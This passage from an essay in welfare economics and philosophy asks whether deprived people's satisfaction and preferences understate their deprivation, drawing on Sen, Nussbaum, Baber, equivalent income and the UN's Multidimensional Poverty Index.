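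The ladder question may make people think about money and status more than the word "satisfied" does. If so, neither question is simply the right one, because a person can place herself low on the ladder and still feel satisfied without contradicting herself. Sen's critique looks much stronger against a government that uses the satisfaction question than against one that uses the ladder.

### Satisfied people with little money

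Galbraith and his co-authors also had new data from 2,966 people in 19 places in 18 countries. Most were Indigenous people or others who lived by farming, herding, fishing or gathering. Their average life satisfaction was 6.8 on a scale from 0 to 10. In four of the places the average was above 8, as high as in the richest countries.

Only 64% of households had received any cash during the study, so the researchers estimated income from the local price of goods people had bought, such as phones, fishing nets and motorbikes. The value of these goods per person is a rough measure of monetary poverty in these places.

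| Place | Goods per person | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Western highlands, Guatemala | $560 | 8.6 |
| Juruá River, Brazil | $232 | 8.4 |
| Shangri-la, China | $3,149 | 7.9 |
| Illizi, Algeria | $24 | 6.9 |
| Ordos Desert, China | $4,376 | 5.3 |
| Bassari Country, Senegal | $27 | 5.2 |
| Chiredzi, Zimbabwe | $4 | 5.1 |

The main result doesn't extend to the poorest places. In six of the 19, people owned less than $50 worth of bought goods each, and average satisfaction was 5.6, compared with 7.3 in the other 13. However, all six are in Africa, and the five most satisfied places are all in Latin America. Money may matter less here than regional differences in how people live or how they answer such questions.

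People in some places seem to have used the scale differently. In Kumbungu, Ghana, 174 people averaged 5.5 with a standard deviation of only 0.5, which can happen only if nearly everyone answered 5 or 6. The way interviewers asked the question may also have affected the answers. In four places they gave examples of satisfying and unsatisfying lives, and the average there was 5.8, against 7.1 elsewhere. Galbraith and his co-authors note that this difference is not statistically significant, but with only four places in one group, even a real effect of that size would be easy to miss.

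If the high scores are roughly right, these people may be doing well in ways that income misses. A study of 33 similar communities in the tropics found an average cash income of $505 a year per adult from wages and business. Adding the estimated value of crops, livestock, forest products and other income brought the total to $1,852, so a family with almost no money may still eat well. Galbraith and his co-authors also mention trust, close relations with family and neighbours, and time spent in nature. Several of these are on Nussbaum's list of capabilities, so a capability metric would also rate some of these communities well above what their income suggests, in which case satisfaction and capabilities agree and income is the misleading measure.

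Galbraith and his co-authors accept that some of the communities struggle to meet basic needs and stay healthy. They did not compare people's satisfaction with the results of medical examinations, as Banerjee, Deaton and Duflo could in Udaipur. So we can't tell whether the satisfaction score of 8.6 in Guatemala comes from people who are well nourished and can see a doctor, or from people who have learnt to live without these things.

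People's own explanations of their satisfaction are only partly helpful. *Happy just because* reports satisfaction slightly above neutral among people interviewed in three Indigenous societies. Many of the satisfied people gave no detailed reason. Health was a common explanation in all three societies, and social life was a less common one. People can be wrong about their health, though we should probably believe what they say about their friends.

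How we interpret people's satisfaction also depends on whether they know of other ways to live. *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People* reviews earlier fieldwork in which Inuit, Maasai and Amish people reported generally high satisfaction, with the most traditional group of Maasai the most satisfied. The Amish live among richer neighbours and know what they are going without, so it is hard to attribute their satisfaction to ignorance of alternatives. A herder who has never been to a town could be satisfied for equally good reasons, or because she hasn't had the chance to compare.

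### Where the critique fits

The evidence is mostly against the idea that poor people generally become satisfied with poverty. Germans who became poor stayed less satisfied, most slum families were unhappy with their shacks and their lives, and people in poor countries put themselves low on the ladder. The slum families and the people interviewed in Calcutta are closer than the Germans to the people Sen had in mind, and they were not content either. They may still be less dissatisfied than their circumstances warrant, but we can't tell from satisfaction scores alone.

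The critique is stronger against questions about satisfaction than against the ladder, and stronger as a warning that a later survey can miss the value of an improvement. It may also hold for some kinds of deprivation more than others. People in the slums complained about their roofs and villagers in Udaipur about their finances, but the villagers were much less troubled by their poor health. A leaking roof is hard to ignore, but someone who has been anaemic for years may think tiredness is normal.

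## Can happiness and desire theories answer the critique?

Few poor people seem to be content with poverty, but Sen and Nussbaum's critique requires only that some are, or that some are content despite particular deprivations, as the villagers in Udaipur nearly were with their health. Some defenders of happiness and desire theories deny that the people in the standard examples want so little, while others accept that a happy deprived person is doing well.

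### Would the women choose something better?

The philosopher Baber argues in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) that Nussbaum misdescribes the women in her own stories. Baber defines a preference as a disposition to choose, so a person prefers *x* to *y* if she would choose *x* after deliberating properly with all the relevant information. A student who takes Spanish because she has never heard of Sanskrit may therefore prefer Sanskrit. A person can also stop longing for something and still prefer it. Baber, who diets, no longer craves bread and cheese but would eat them at once if they stopped being fattening.

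By this definition, Elster's fox preferred the grapes all along. He only talked himself out of longing for them, and he would jump if they came within reach. Jayamma, who carried bricks for forty-five years without complaint, would most like a better job. Her second choice is her present job without anger, and her last is the same job with anger. She reasonably believes that she can't get a better job, so she settles for not being angry.

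Vasanti most preferred a home without beatings, then a home with occasional beatings, then no home at all. She thought she could have only the last two, but her family took her back, contrary to custom, and she then left her husband. On Baber's account, her beliefs about what was possible changed, but her ranking did not. Both women were badly off by their own preferences, and a desire theorist can say so without a list of central goods.

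Baber can also explain why getting what we want is usually better than ceasing to want it. The dieter who has stopped longing for cheese still has an unsatisfied preference for it. If welfare were just the absence of unmet longings, it would make sense to get rid of longings whenever that was easier than satisfying them.

Baber uses the Stockholm bank robbery of 1973 as an example of preferences that really did change. Robbers held several employees hostage in the vault, and some of the hostages became attached to them. One telephoned the prime minister and begged him to let her leave with the robbers. By contrast, the women Nussbaum describes took better options once they were convinced these were real. Baber concludes that adaptive preferences exist but are much rarer than Nussbaum thinks.

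This test is useful, but it can support Baber's view more easily than it can count against it. Baber takes accepting an offer as evidence that a deprived person preferred it all along, but says that people may refuse an improvement at first because they doubt it will work. The case of the women near Mahabubnagar doesn't settle the matter either, because the government programme may have told them what they could get, as Baber thinks, or changed what they wanted, as Nussbaum thinks. Baber is surely right that they never liked being malnourished, but it is less clear that every case is like food and water.

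Surveys about wife-beating are a harder test. In Rwanda, 96% of women told the World Values Survey that it can be justified. Baber suspects that many women answering such surveys report the local rules, since someone who knows no others may not distinguish what people allow from what is right. The share of Nigerian women who accepted wife-beating fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013, and in several African countries the women who rejected it tended to have more schooling and money. Baber takes this to mean that the women learnt about other ways of living. But a girl who goes to school may also come to think more of herself, and Nussbaum would ask whether we call that change "information" only because we like the result. Baber allows that some women might know all the alternatives and still prefer to live by a code that condones beating, in which case a desire theorist could not object on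 their behalf.

Baber's defence also makes welfare harder to measure. A shopper who picks a breakfast cereal can see all the others on the shelf, so her choice reveals her preference. Baber accepts that the big decisions in life are not like that. An economist who watched Vasanti during her marriage would have recorded each year that she chose to stay, but those choices would not have revealed her preference.

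A ranking of one person's options also doesn't show how well off she is compared with anyone else. Baber insists that preferences show only which of two situations is better for a person, and that the ranking has no top or bottom. So Jayamma's ranking shows that she would be better off with a better job, but not that she is worse off than the owner of the kiln. Baber says that poor women are much worse off than people in rich countries. This is obviously true, but each woman's ranking isn't enough to establish it.

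### Informed desire and authentic satisfaction

Baber's account requires full information, like those of Harsanyi and Brandt. Such theories discount wants that rest on ignorance, so they handle the case of a woman who doesn't know that she is anaemic or that the clinic is free.

According to *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015), Nussbaum trusts informed preferences only so far as they lead people to want what they ought to value. If a fully informed woman still wants very little, an informed-desire theorist has to say that she is right about her own good. Nussbaum can say that she is wrong, but only by relying on her list of central capabilities.

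L. W. Sumner's *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996) takes a similar approach to satisfaction. It counts satisfaction with one's life as well-being only if the satisfaction is "authentic", meaning informed and autonomous. Sen's man who is content because of propaganda fails the autonomy condition, and a woman who doesn't know she has anaemia may fail the information condition.

Autonomy is hard to require, however. The philosopher Serene Khader argues in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that people with adaptive preferences can still be autonomous. A widow might go hungry so that her children can eat, because she loves them and because they will support her when she is old. She is autonomous if that means thinking carefully about her own priorities. Requiring her to refuse to put herself last would mean judging her by an ideal of how women should live, much as Nussbaum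 accused Harsanyi of doing. Khader also worries that treating such people as lacking autonomy would encourage objectionable ways of changing their minds.

A survey can't distinguish authentic satisfaction from inauthentic satisfaction. If two women both rate their lives at 7, an official who follows Sumner has to find out whether each of them can read, has seen a doctor, and could leave her husband if she wanted to, which are the facts that a capability metric records.

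In a later essay, Sumner argued that Sen's theory and utilitarianism converge once both are read in the same way. This is plausible if we read both as advice to governments, since a utilitarian like Pigou also wanted governments to secure food, schooling and medical care. It is less plausible if we read both as accounts of what is good in itself. A utilitarian who cares only about happiness would say that a malnourished woman can be doing as well as an equally content woman who eats properly, and Sen would disagree.

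### Contentment and happiness in Mill

Mill's version of utilitarianism leaves more room for Sen's judgement. Sumner separates its claim that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end from its claim that happiness consists of pleasure and freedom from pain. Mill also thought that some pleasures are of a higher quality than others, so someone who has known only the lower ones may think she is happy, yet be less happy than a less satisfied person who has known the higher ones. Because Mill valued the capability to be happy, Qizilbash thinks he held a form of the capability approach that was consistent with his utilitarianism.

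Mill's ranking of pleasures answers the critique better for some kinds of deprivation than for others. A woman who never learnt to read has missed many of the pleasures he ranked highest, however content she is. But a malnourished poet may use her higher faculties every day. Mill could count her hunger as a loss only if it caused her pain, dulled her mind or shortened her life.

Mill proposed ranking two pleasures by asking people who have experienced both. Most deprived people have experienced only a deprived life, so their own answers can't settle which life is better. People who have lived both may simply favour the one they have now. Mill's theory remains utilitarian, but an official applying it could not rely on satisfaction surveys alone and would also have to find out which abilities people have and use.

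### Is adaptation a red herring?

The philosopher Dale Dorsey has argued that when we should disregard someone's preference, the reason is never that it is adaptive. She may be misinformed, for example, or she may want something that is bad for her. A woman who came to love lentils because her parents couldn't afford meat has adapted to poverty, but few people would say we should ignore her taste for lentils. A preference can also be a poor guide to welfare without being adaptive, as when a rich man wants to drink himself to death.

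Nussbaum could agree with much of this, because she doesn't judge a preference by its origin either. But adaptation can still be a useful warning. If we know that people have grown up without doctors, we have reason to distrust their reports of good health before we know which of them are ill. Dorsey's argument is about which preferences deserve weight, so it doesn't count against using adaptation this way.

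*What are Adaptive Preferences?* calls a preference "well-being adaptive" if it is irrational and a poor guide to the person's interests, and "justice adaptive" if it is a poor guide to what she is entitled to. The hungry widow who feeds her children first may be right about her own interests, but that doesn't make her malnutrition less urgent than a widower's when a government decides how to spend its health budget. This distinction won't persuade a committed welfarist, who thinks people's entitlements follow directly from their interests. But everyone else can use it to discount the widow's contentment without calling her irrational, which was one of Baber's main complaints about Nussbaum.

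### The hedonist reply

Hedonists, who think welfare consists in pleasure, can accept the case. Van der Deijl's *Which Problem of Adaptation?* (2017) separates two arguments that Sen's readers often treat as one. The first is that contented deprived people are happy but not well off. The second is that they say they are happy but are not.

A hedonist can reject the first argument. Van der Deijl quotes the economists Marc Fleurbaey and Didier Blanchet, who say that if happiness is people's ultimate goal, we should worry about the ills they don't adapt to, "such as pain and noise". *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* describes other conclusions people have drawn from the same facts. Some conclude that welfare policies are futile, and others that we need a less subjective idea of welfare. Van der Deijl also points out that Buddhists, Epicureans and Stoics all recommended wanting less, and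 objects that Sen merely assumes that a happy poor person is doing badly.

This seems half right. Sen's examples won't persuade anyone who is already sure that only happiness matters. But most people haven't made up their minds about what welfare is, and for them a judgement about a particular case is a reasonable place to start.

Hedonists still have many reasons to object to poverty. Poor people are more likely to fall ill, to be overworked and to lose relatives early, and they tend to die younger. Suppose two women are content at a steady 7 out of 10, one for 55 years and the other for 70. Multiplying the level by the years gives the first woman 385 units of happiness and the second 490. A satisfaction survey would record a 7 for each woman while she was alive but miss the fifteen years of happiness the first didn't live to have, so hedonists have their own reasons not to rely on it.

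The hedonist may also object that a deprived person has lost the chance of a happier life. The philosopher Mark Chekola prefers to say that such a person may have a happy life under severe and unjustified limitations, but would have a better one with richer alternatives. A hedonist can agree only if "better" means happier. But the Latin American families soon lost most of the satisfaction they had gained from their new houses. If people get used to improvements as well as to hardship, the hardship may have reduced their happiness only a little, and the hedonist loses most of her reason to object to it. She then has to give a painful tooth priority over painless anaemia, unless the anaemia will shorten someone's life. Hedonists can accept that consistently, and some will.

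The second argument is more awkward for hedonists because it concerns whether we can find out how happy people are. Van der Deijl distinguishes two mistakes that people can make about their own happiness. They can overlook part of it, as when someone has been under stress for so long that she no longer notices it. They can also use the scale differently from other people, as happens after a scale shift. Even if happiness is just satisfaction with life, and nobody can be wrong about whether she is satisfied, people may still mean different things by "very satisfied".

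Van der Deijl supports this with a thought experiment from Fleurbaey and Blanchet, in which Europe stagnates over the next century while in North America output per head rises tenfold and lifespans double. Europeans would surely rate their lives lower than they do now, although little in Europe would have changed. Van der Deijl thinks this shows that people's standards change. But the Europeans might really feel worse, out of envy or disappointment, and then their lower ratings would be accurate.

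The usual checks on satisfaction scores don't help much. The scores correlate with unemployment, facial expressions, brain activity and suicide, so they are not just noise. But a measure of how happy people think they are would pass the same checks, as long as people are roughly right about it. Van der Deijl expects differences in standards to average out when researchers compare similar groups. They won't average out between groups that have adapted to different conditions, such as rich and poor people.

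### Equivalent income

Some economists have tried to compare people in a way that respects their preferences and doesn't depend on how cheerful they are. Fleurbaey, Schokkaert and Decancq argue in *What good is happiness?* that if we want to respect people's judgements about their own lives, we should set aside their reported satisfaction and look at how they rank combinations of income, health and so on. Economists can use these rankings to work out an "equivalent income", which Fleurbaey (2008), in *Willingness-to-pay and the equivalence approach*, calculates by taking a person's ordinary income and adding or subtracting what she would pay for various things.

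Suppose Eva is in poor health with an income of 100, and thinks her life is exactly as good as a healthy life on 60. Her equivalent income is then 60. Fay is healthy with an income of 70, so her equivalent income is 70. Eva is therefore worse off than Fay, although she is richer and may well be more satisfied with her life.

Sen's cheerful disabled man would get much more help under this measure. Suppose he and the pleasure-wizard each have an income of 50, and he would give up 30 of it to be able to move about. His equivalent income is 20 and the pleasure-wizard's is 50, so anyone who wants to make equivalent incomes more equal will give the disabled man more money, however cheerful he is. A taste for champagne doesn't entitle anyone to extra money, because a healthy person with no other disadvantages has an equivalent income equal to her actual income.

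The equivalent income method also avoids the bias against poor people that arises when economists compare how much people would pay. It subtracts what a poor woman would pay from her own income, so if she has 10 and would give up 4, her equivalent income is 6 and she still ranks at the bottom. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert note in *Behavioral Economics and Distribution* that this approach can give priority to the worse-off while respecting individual preferences.

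Economists can estimate people's equivalent incomes by asking them what they would give up, or indirectly from satisfaction surveys, as *Happiness, Equivalent Incomes and Respect for Individual Preferences* does with Russian data from 1995 to 2003. Suppose a survey followed people like Eva for years and found that halving their income lowered their satisfaction by 0.4 points, while losing their health lowered it by 0.3. Losing their health would then be as bad as three-quarters of a halving, which would take an income of 100 down to about 59 (100 × 0.5^0.75).

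Someone who is always cheerful gives high numbers both before and after a loss, so her cheerfulness cancels out. If she uses only half as much of the scale as other people, both her losses are halved, to 0.2 and 0.15, and the answer is still 59. But if her scale shifts because she has fallen ill, the shift will distort the result. In the Russian data, the groups that were worst off by equivalent income were different from those that were worst off by satisfaction scores or by spending.

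*Does going beyond income make a difference?* calls equivalent income a non-welfarist measure, even when economists calculate it from satisfaction scores. That fits Sen's definition, since two equally satisfied people can have very different equivalent incomes.

Equivalent income still depends on what people value, so the undercount can return. If Eva has been ill for so long that she has come to value health very little, and would give up only 5 for it, her equivalent income is 95. She then seems better off than Fay, though her health has not improved. Whether this happens depends on what has adapted and on how the economist found out what she values.

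| Eva's state of mind | Satisfaction score | Equivalent income, if economists ask her | Equivalent income, from the satisfaction of people like her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful by nature, but minds being ill | High | 60 | About 60 |
| Has got used to being ill, but still values health | High | 60 | About 95 |
| No longer values health | High | 95 | About 95 |

The last column assumes that other people in poor health feel as Eva does. If they have got used to illness, so that it lowers their satisfaction by only 0.03 points, the same calculation gives 95 (100 × 0.5^0.075). Asking the woman in the middle row is much better than inferring, but asking doesn't help in the last row, or if she doesn't know that she is ill.

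The undercount is limited, though, because a poor woman who no longer values health has an equivalent income slightly below her actual one and therefore still counts as poor. Equivalent income can miss illness, isolation or illiteracy, but not a lack of money, unless a woman's husband controls the family's income and the economist assumes they share it equally.

Economists also have to choose a standard state for the comparison, and the choice can change who comes out worse off. In the example it was good health. If it were poor health, Eva's equivalent income would be 100, because she is already in that state. If Fay thinks that 70 with good health is only as good as 75 with poor health, her equivalent income would be 75, and she would rank below Eva. Good health seems the more sensible standard, since it lets us compare healthy people by their incomes alone. But this is the economist's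 judgement and doesn't follow from either woman's preferences.

### Which utility metrics survive?

The critique succeeds against using satisfaction scores to decide who is worst off among people who have adapted to very different conditions, and hedonists and defenders of equivalent income both have reasons to agree. It also succeeds against metrics based on how strongly people feel their desires, or on what they choose when they have few options. Baber's defence of preferences depends on not inferring them from either.

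Informed desire, authentic satisfaction, Mill's happiness and equivalent income can all withstand the critique if their defenders make some revisions. But to apply any of the revised accounts to a deprived woman, an official has to find out what is wrong with her health, what she knows and what realistic alternatives she has. The official still needs her own report for some purposes, such as learning whether she is in pain or which trade-offs she would accept, but can't rely on it alone.

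Hedonism also survives the critique as a theory of welfare, at least for people who don't share Sen's judgement about the contented poor. Disagreement also remains over the woman who is well informed, free to choose, and still wants very little. Baber would want her to have more options and Nussbaum would want her to have the capabilities on Nussbaum's list, so both would probably build a clinic within her reach. They might disagree if money were short and she said, after thinking it over, that she would never use the clinic.

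## Do capability measures avoid the problem?

An official who asks about a woman's health, schooling and options is collecting much of what a capability metric records, whichever theory of welfare the official holds. The best-known capability metric is the global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes with researchers at Oxford University. It leaves out satisfaction. But somebody had to decide what to include, and if the people concerned make that decision, their choices may also reflect adaptation to their circumstances.

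### How the index works

The method in UNDP's *Technical note. Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2025) gives each household a deprivation score in which health, education and standard of living each count for a third.

| Dimension | A household is deprived if | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Health | any child, or any adult under 70, is undernourished | 1/6 |
| Health | a child in the family has died in the past five years | 1/6 |
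| Education | nobody old enough has completed six years of school | 1/6 |
| Education | a child who should be in school, up to class 8, is not | 1/6 |
| Standard of living | it has no electricity | 1/18 |
| Standard of living | it has no decent toilet of its own | 1/18 |
| Standard of living | it has no safe drinking water within a 30-minute round trip | 1/18 |
| Standard of living | its floor, walls or roof are of natural or makeshift materials | 1/18 |
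| Standard of living | it cooks with dung, wood, charcoal or coal | 1/18 |
| Standard of living | it has no car or truck, and at most one of eight other items, such as a radio or a bicycle | 1/18 |

The score is the sum of the weights. If it is a third or more, everyone in the household counts as poor.

Suppose Bina, who needed the food parcel but rated her life at 7 out of 10, has a body mass index below 18.5, which counts as undernourished for an adult. Her family has no electricity, shares a latrine with the neighbours and cooks with wood, but does well on everything else. Its score is 1/6 + 3/18, which is exactly a third, so it counts as poor, however satisfied Bina is. If the family got electricity, its score would fall to 5/18, or about 28%, and it would count as "vulnerable" but not poor, although Bina would be just as undernourished.

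UNDP calculates a country's MPI by multiplying *H*, the share of people who are poor, by *A*, the average score of those people. Its technical note uses an imaginary village of four households, with 4, 7, 5 and 4 members and scores of 22.2%, 72.2%, 38.9% and 50%. The 16 people in the last three households are poor, out of 20 in the village, so *H* is 0.8. Their average score is about 56%, so the village's MPI is 0.8 × 0.56, or 0.45.

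Multiplying by *A* gives a government some credit for helping people who remain poor. If the household of seven got electricity, its score would fall to 66.7%. All seven people would still be poor, so *H* would not change, but the MPI would fall to 0.43.

The latest edition, UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026), covers 108 countries with 6.3 billion people and counts 1.2 billion of them (18.9%) as poor. More than half of the poor are children. UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) reports that the number of poor people rose by 51.5 million from the previous update, the first increase since the index began in 2010. However, part of a rise between editions may have happened years earlier, because updates can use old surveys. The 2025 edition, for example, still relied on 2014 data for China and Libya.

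Contentment has little effect on these scores. Interviewers record heights and weights, and otherwise ask mostly about plain facts. A woman who has got used to having no toilet still knows she doesn't have one. In Udaipur, where most villagers rated their health generously, the average man was thin enough to count as undernourished.

The index also undercounts deprivation, however, because it treats a household as a unit. If a husband has finished six years of school, his family does not count as deprived in schooling, even if his wife can't read. Sen's account of bargaining within families suggests that there are many such couples. In nutrition, the whole household counts as deprived even if only the wife is undernourished, so the index captures her hunger but counts her husband as deprived too.

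### Why the index records achievements and not options

Most items in the index are functionings, such as being well nourished, or goods, such as a radio, rather than capabilities. In Sen's example, one starving person is fasting for religious reasons and another can't afford food, yet each would add one-sixth to their household's score.

Sen suggested describing functionings more richly, so that fasting counts as a different functioning from going hungry for lack of food. An interviewer could try this by asking people who lack something whether they can't get it or don't want it. But a woman who stopped wanting it because she couldn't get it may say she doesn't want it. The interviewer would then miss her deprivation, as a satisfaction survey would.

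Checking people's options without relying on their answers is hard, because a meal someone could have eaten, unlike one she did eat, leaves no trace. To know whether a woman could use a clinic, we need to know whether it would be open when she arrived, whether her husband would let her go, and what would happen to her if he objected. Options can also exclude each other. A mother may be able to take a job or look after her baby but not both, so a survey that counted each option separately would overstate her freedom.

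Sen pointed out that freedom depends on how good someone's options are as well as how many there are. A choice between a good job and a bad one offers more freedom than a choice between two bad ones. So even with a full list of someone's options, measuring their freedom requires somebody to judge how good those options are, including the ones the person didn't take.

The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns describes another difficulty in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. A woman may have a real option but believe that she doesn't, or that someone like her shouldn't take it. A capability metric would still give her the full score and treat her decision as a free choice. Tania Burchardt found signs of this in the 1970 British Cohort Study. Among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they did. Burchardt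 considered such a systematic link between disadvantage and choice unjust.

The finding does not show how much of the link was adaptation. A teenager from a poor family may instead leave school because the family needs another wage. Whether she left for that reason or because she had adapted her hopes to her circumstances, we would be wrong to record that she was as free to stay as her classmates.

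Governments therefore have to choose which mistake to risk. They may count people who fast as deprived if they record functionings, or count people who have learnt not to choose as free if they record capabilities. The first mistake is minor for nutrition, since few people go hungry by choice. It would be much worse for religion or politics, where many people stay away from churches and polling stations because they want to. The MPI's reliance on functionings is easier to defend because the index covers only basic things.

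### Who chooses the weights?

A critic of the capability approach can still ask why these ten items matter and why they have these weights. Under these weights, one undernourished person in a household counts as much as having no electricity, sharing a toilet and cooking with wood combined. No survey could show that this is correct. Sen accepted that people's "doings" and "beings" are practically endless and that choosing the important ones is already a value judgement.

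Letting the people whose lives the index describes set its weights can hide their deprivation. Suppose that nobody in a household has completed six years of school and that a ten-year-old daughter is not in school. The two education items give the household a score of a third, which makes it poor. Now suppose the village votes on the weights. Hardly anyone there has been to school, and the villagers cut education's share of the total weight from a third to a tenth. The household's score falls to a tenth, and the girl no longer counts as poor.

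This is awkward for anyone who accepts Sen's critique. The villagers' deprivation still looks smaller because deprived people have come to expect little, even though nobody used the villagers' happiness or desires to measure it. A defender of utility metrics could fairly say that the capability approach excludes what deprived people want but still counts what they value.

Robeyns thinks adaptation causes trouble for a capability theory in two cases. One is when the people concerned choose its dimensions, since a group brought up to expect little may leave out things it could achieve with some social change. The other is when the theory counts capabilities instead of functionings. The MPI avoids both problems, because experts chose its items and interviewers record what people have achieved. But the experts' choice also needs a defence, and the possibility that the people concerned would choose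 badly doesn't provide one.

Part of Sen's answer is to distinguish what a person wants from what she would value "on serious and fearless reflection", and to judge by the second. This helps with the woman who is afraid or has lost hope, but less with a woman who has never thought about schooling, and we can't observe what she would conclude if she reflected fearlessly.

Sen also distinguished two sources of weights, the person's own values ("self-evaluation") and values widely shared in her society ("standard-evaluation"). He thought the choice should depend on the purpose, and that shared standards suit the study of poverty. His example was *Poor Britain*, in which Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley asked people in long questionnaires what nobody should have to go without. The answers were fairly uniform, and about a seventh of the population fell below the resulting standard.

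A shared standard dilutes the adapted values of the poorest people with those of everyone else. This helps when the rest of society has higher expectations, but not when it thinks that widows need little or that girls don't need school.

Adapted values have a limited effect, though, because some comparisons don't depend on the weights. In the technical note's village, the household of four with the lowest score has lost a child and cooks with wood. The household of seven has both of these deprivations and five others, so it is worse off whatever the weights. The other two households are harder to rank. One has a hungry member, no clean water and no proper toilet. The other has lost a child, has nobody with six years of school and owns very little. UNDP's weights put the second further below the line, at 50% against 38.9%, but someone who cared more about hunger and water could reverse the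 order. So people who are deprived in almost everything will rank near the bottom even under the villagers' weights, but people with one or two serious deprivations, like the girl who stays at home, may be missed.

Nussbaum would keep schooling on her list of capabilities even if a village voted against it. She bases the list on human dignity and checks it against what people want after free and informed discussion. But the check can never fail if we treat every woman's rejection of an item as a sign that she has adapted to deprivation. Nussbaum partly avoids this problem by giving particular weight to women who have lived both with and without a capability, and she gave property a larger place after Indian women convinced her of its importance. An index that never changed in response to such people would be much harder to defend.

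### Can discussion correct adapted values?

Sen relies on public reasoning and Nussbaum on a list partly because they differ in how far they expect discussion to correct values that people have adapted to deprivation. A community can safely choose its own weights for capabilities if discussion tends to correct those values, but if discussion tends to repeat them, a vote makes those values look more legitimate than they are.

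There is some reason for optimism. Robeyns cites Ina Conradie's project with women in a South African township, which used discussion to explore their aspirations. Solava Ibrahim proposes a similar process for development projects, in which people reflect critically on their lives, form hopes for something better and plan how to get it. Ibrahim thinks low aspirations may hinder this process but are likely to change through it. These projects are suggestive, but they work with small groups, and a woman who changes her mind after talking to a researcher may have corrected her values or just responded to a new influence.

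How much a discussion can change must depend largely on who takes part. If five of the twenty mothers in a village would like their daughters to go to school, and each thinks she is the only one, a single honest meeting could change a lot. If none of the twenty has ever considered it, even a long discussion may change nothing. The women near Mahabubnagar began to protest about their water after a government programme from outside the village, not after talking among themselves.

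Fear also keeps some people quiet. A woman who depends on her husband for food has a lot to lose by contradicting him in public, so the people with the most adapted or most hidden values may be the least likely to speak. Discussion seems most likely to correct people's values when some of those present have lived differently and nobody can punish anyone for what she says, conditions that few village meetings or parliaments meet.

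Khader gives outsiders a specific but limited role. Khader calls a preference adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and we think she would not have formed it in better ones. A development worker who suspects that a preference is adaptive must first talk with the people concerned to find out how it affects them. If the suspicion holds up, they look together for a way to change things.

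The outsider's standard therefore comes in at the beginning, so this approach still requires a choice between public discussion and a list. But the standard is modest, because people from different cultures agree more about basic flourishing than about the good life as a whole. The people concerned can also tell the worker that she has misunderstood, which isn't possible with an index.

### When the index counts too many people as deprived

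An outside index can also classify people as deprived when they have good reasons for living as they do. A family might live in a forest community like the one on Brazil's Juruá River, where people rated their lives at 8.4 out of 10 on average. Everyone eats well, no child has died, the adults finished six years of school and the children attend it. But the house is made of wood and thatch, and the family cooks with firewood, takes water from the river, and has no electricity, no proper toilet and hardly any of the goods on the index's list. The family is deprived on all six living-standard items, each weighted at one eighteenth, so its score is one third, which is enough to count as poor.

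| | Bina's family | The forest family |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody is undernourished | Yes | No |
| Living-standard deprivations | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Deprivation score | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Counts as poor | Yes | Yes |
| Satisfaction | 7 | 8 |

The main difference between the families is that only one has a hungry member. The separate items show this, but the satisfaction scores and the total deprivation scores do not. Sen was wary of totals for this reason, and asked why anyone should give up "being vaguely right in favour of being precisely wrong". He thought it could sometimes be just as interesting to know that nourishment had improved and housing had got worse as to know whether people were better off "altogether".

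The items reflect a particular way of life. A canvas tent counts as inadequate housing, and the list of assets includes animal carts but not animals. A herder with a hundred cattle, a good tent and one mobile phone is therefore scored as deprived in both housing and assets.

The forest family can still be wrong about some things. Wood smoke damages the lungs and river water can make children ill, whether or not the family minds, so its opinion of the water deserves less weight than its opinion of thatched roofs. The one-third cut-off also gives some protection to people who differ from the norm in only a few ways. An Amish family that refuses electricity and cooks with wood would score about 11% if nothing else counted against it.

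People who look for adaptive preferences can make similar mistakes. Khader describes three, and Robeyns finds her account convincing. One is to blame a woman's psychology for what is really a lack of options, as an observer might have with Jayamma, who carried bricks because nobody would consider a woman for the better jobs. Another is to miss a trade-off, such as the hungry widow's choice to feed her children first. The third is to overlook a good life because it belongs to another culture or class. Robeyns adds that the evidence for adaptation in poor countries is limited, as David Clark found, and advises researchers to consider other explanations before concluding that anyone has adapted.

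Researchers with large surveys can't talk to everyone, but they can look for differences in aspirations between classes, castes or sexes, as Burchardt did. Such differences are a reason to suspect adaptation. Robeyns warns, however, that researchers who spot adapted aspirations may not be able to correct the data for them. To do that, they would need to know what a poor teenager would have hoped for if she had grown up rich.

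### What official measures now combine

Because outside indices make mistakes in both directions, people's own feelings and wishes are still useful. Sen called utility and the standard of living "second cousins rather than siblings". He accepted happiness, desires and choices as relevant to how well people live, but thought desires and choices were ambiguous and biased evidence of what people value.

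If adaptation reduces what people ask for, their complaints are better evidence than their silence. When villagers in Udaipur put their finances on the bottom rung, we should believe that something was wrong, but their middling health ratings don't show that little was wrong with their health. This rule is most useful among people who have little, because someone used to luxury may complain about minor things.

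The newest official proposal mixes the two kinds of evidence. In May 2025 the UN Secretary-General appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP to recommend measures that would supplement gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces. The group's report, *Counting What Counts* (2026), recommends a dashboard of 31 indicators. They include healthy life expectancy, children's reading and mathematics, violence against women by their partners, and the MPI. They also include life satisfaction, loneliness, and whether people feel safe walking alone after dark.

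The experts wanted to measure both objective conditions and people's perceptions because the two often differ. Some of the indicators form natural pairs. If a city has few murders but most women are afraid to go out at night, neither figure alone describes it well.

The dashboard has no rule for cases where the two disagree, and one of its indicators, the share of people satisfied with their last experience of public services, is vulnerable to the problem Sen described. Most patients in Udaipur thought their last visit to a public clinic had helped them, though the smallest clinics were often closed, so a government would need to record opening hours as well.

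The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP also discussed combining some of the indicators into one headline number but could not agree on one. One candidate was household income adjusted for inequality. Another would also reduce a country's figure when its health or environment fell short of a benchmark such as the world median, with weights that reflect people's preferences. This resembles equivalent income, which subtracts from people's incomes what they would pay for good health.

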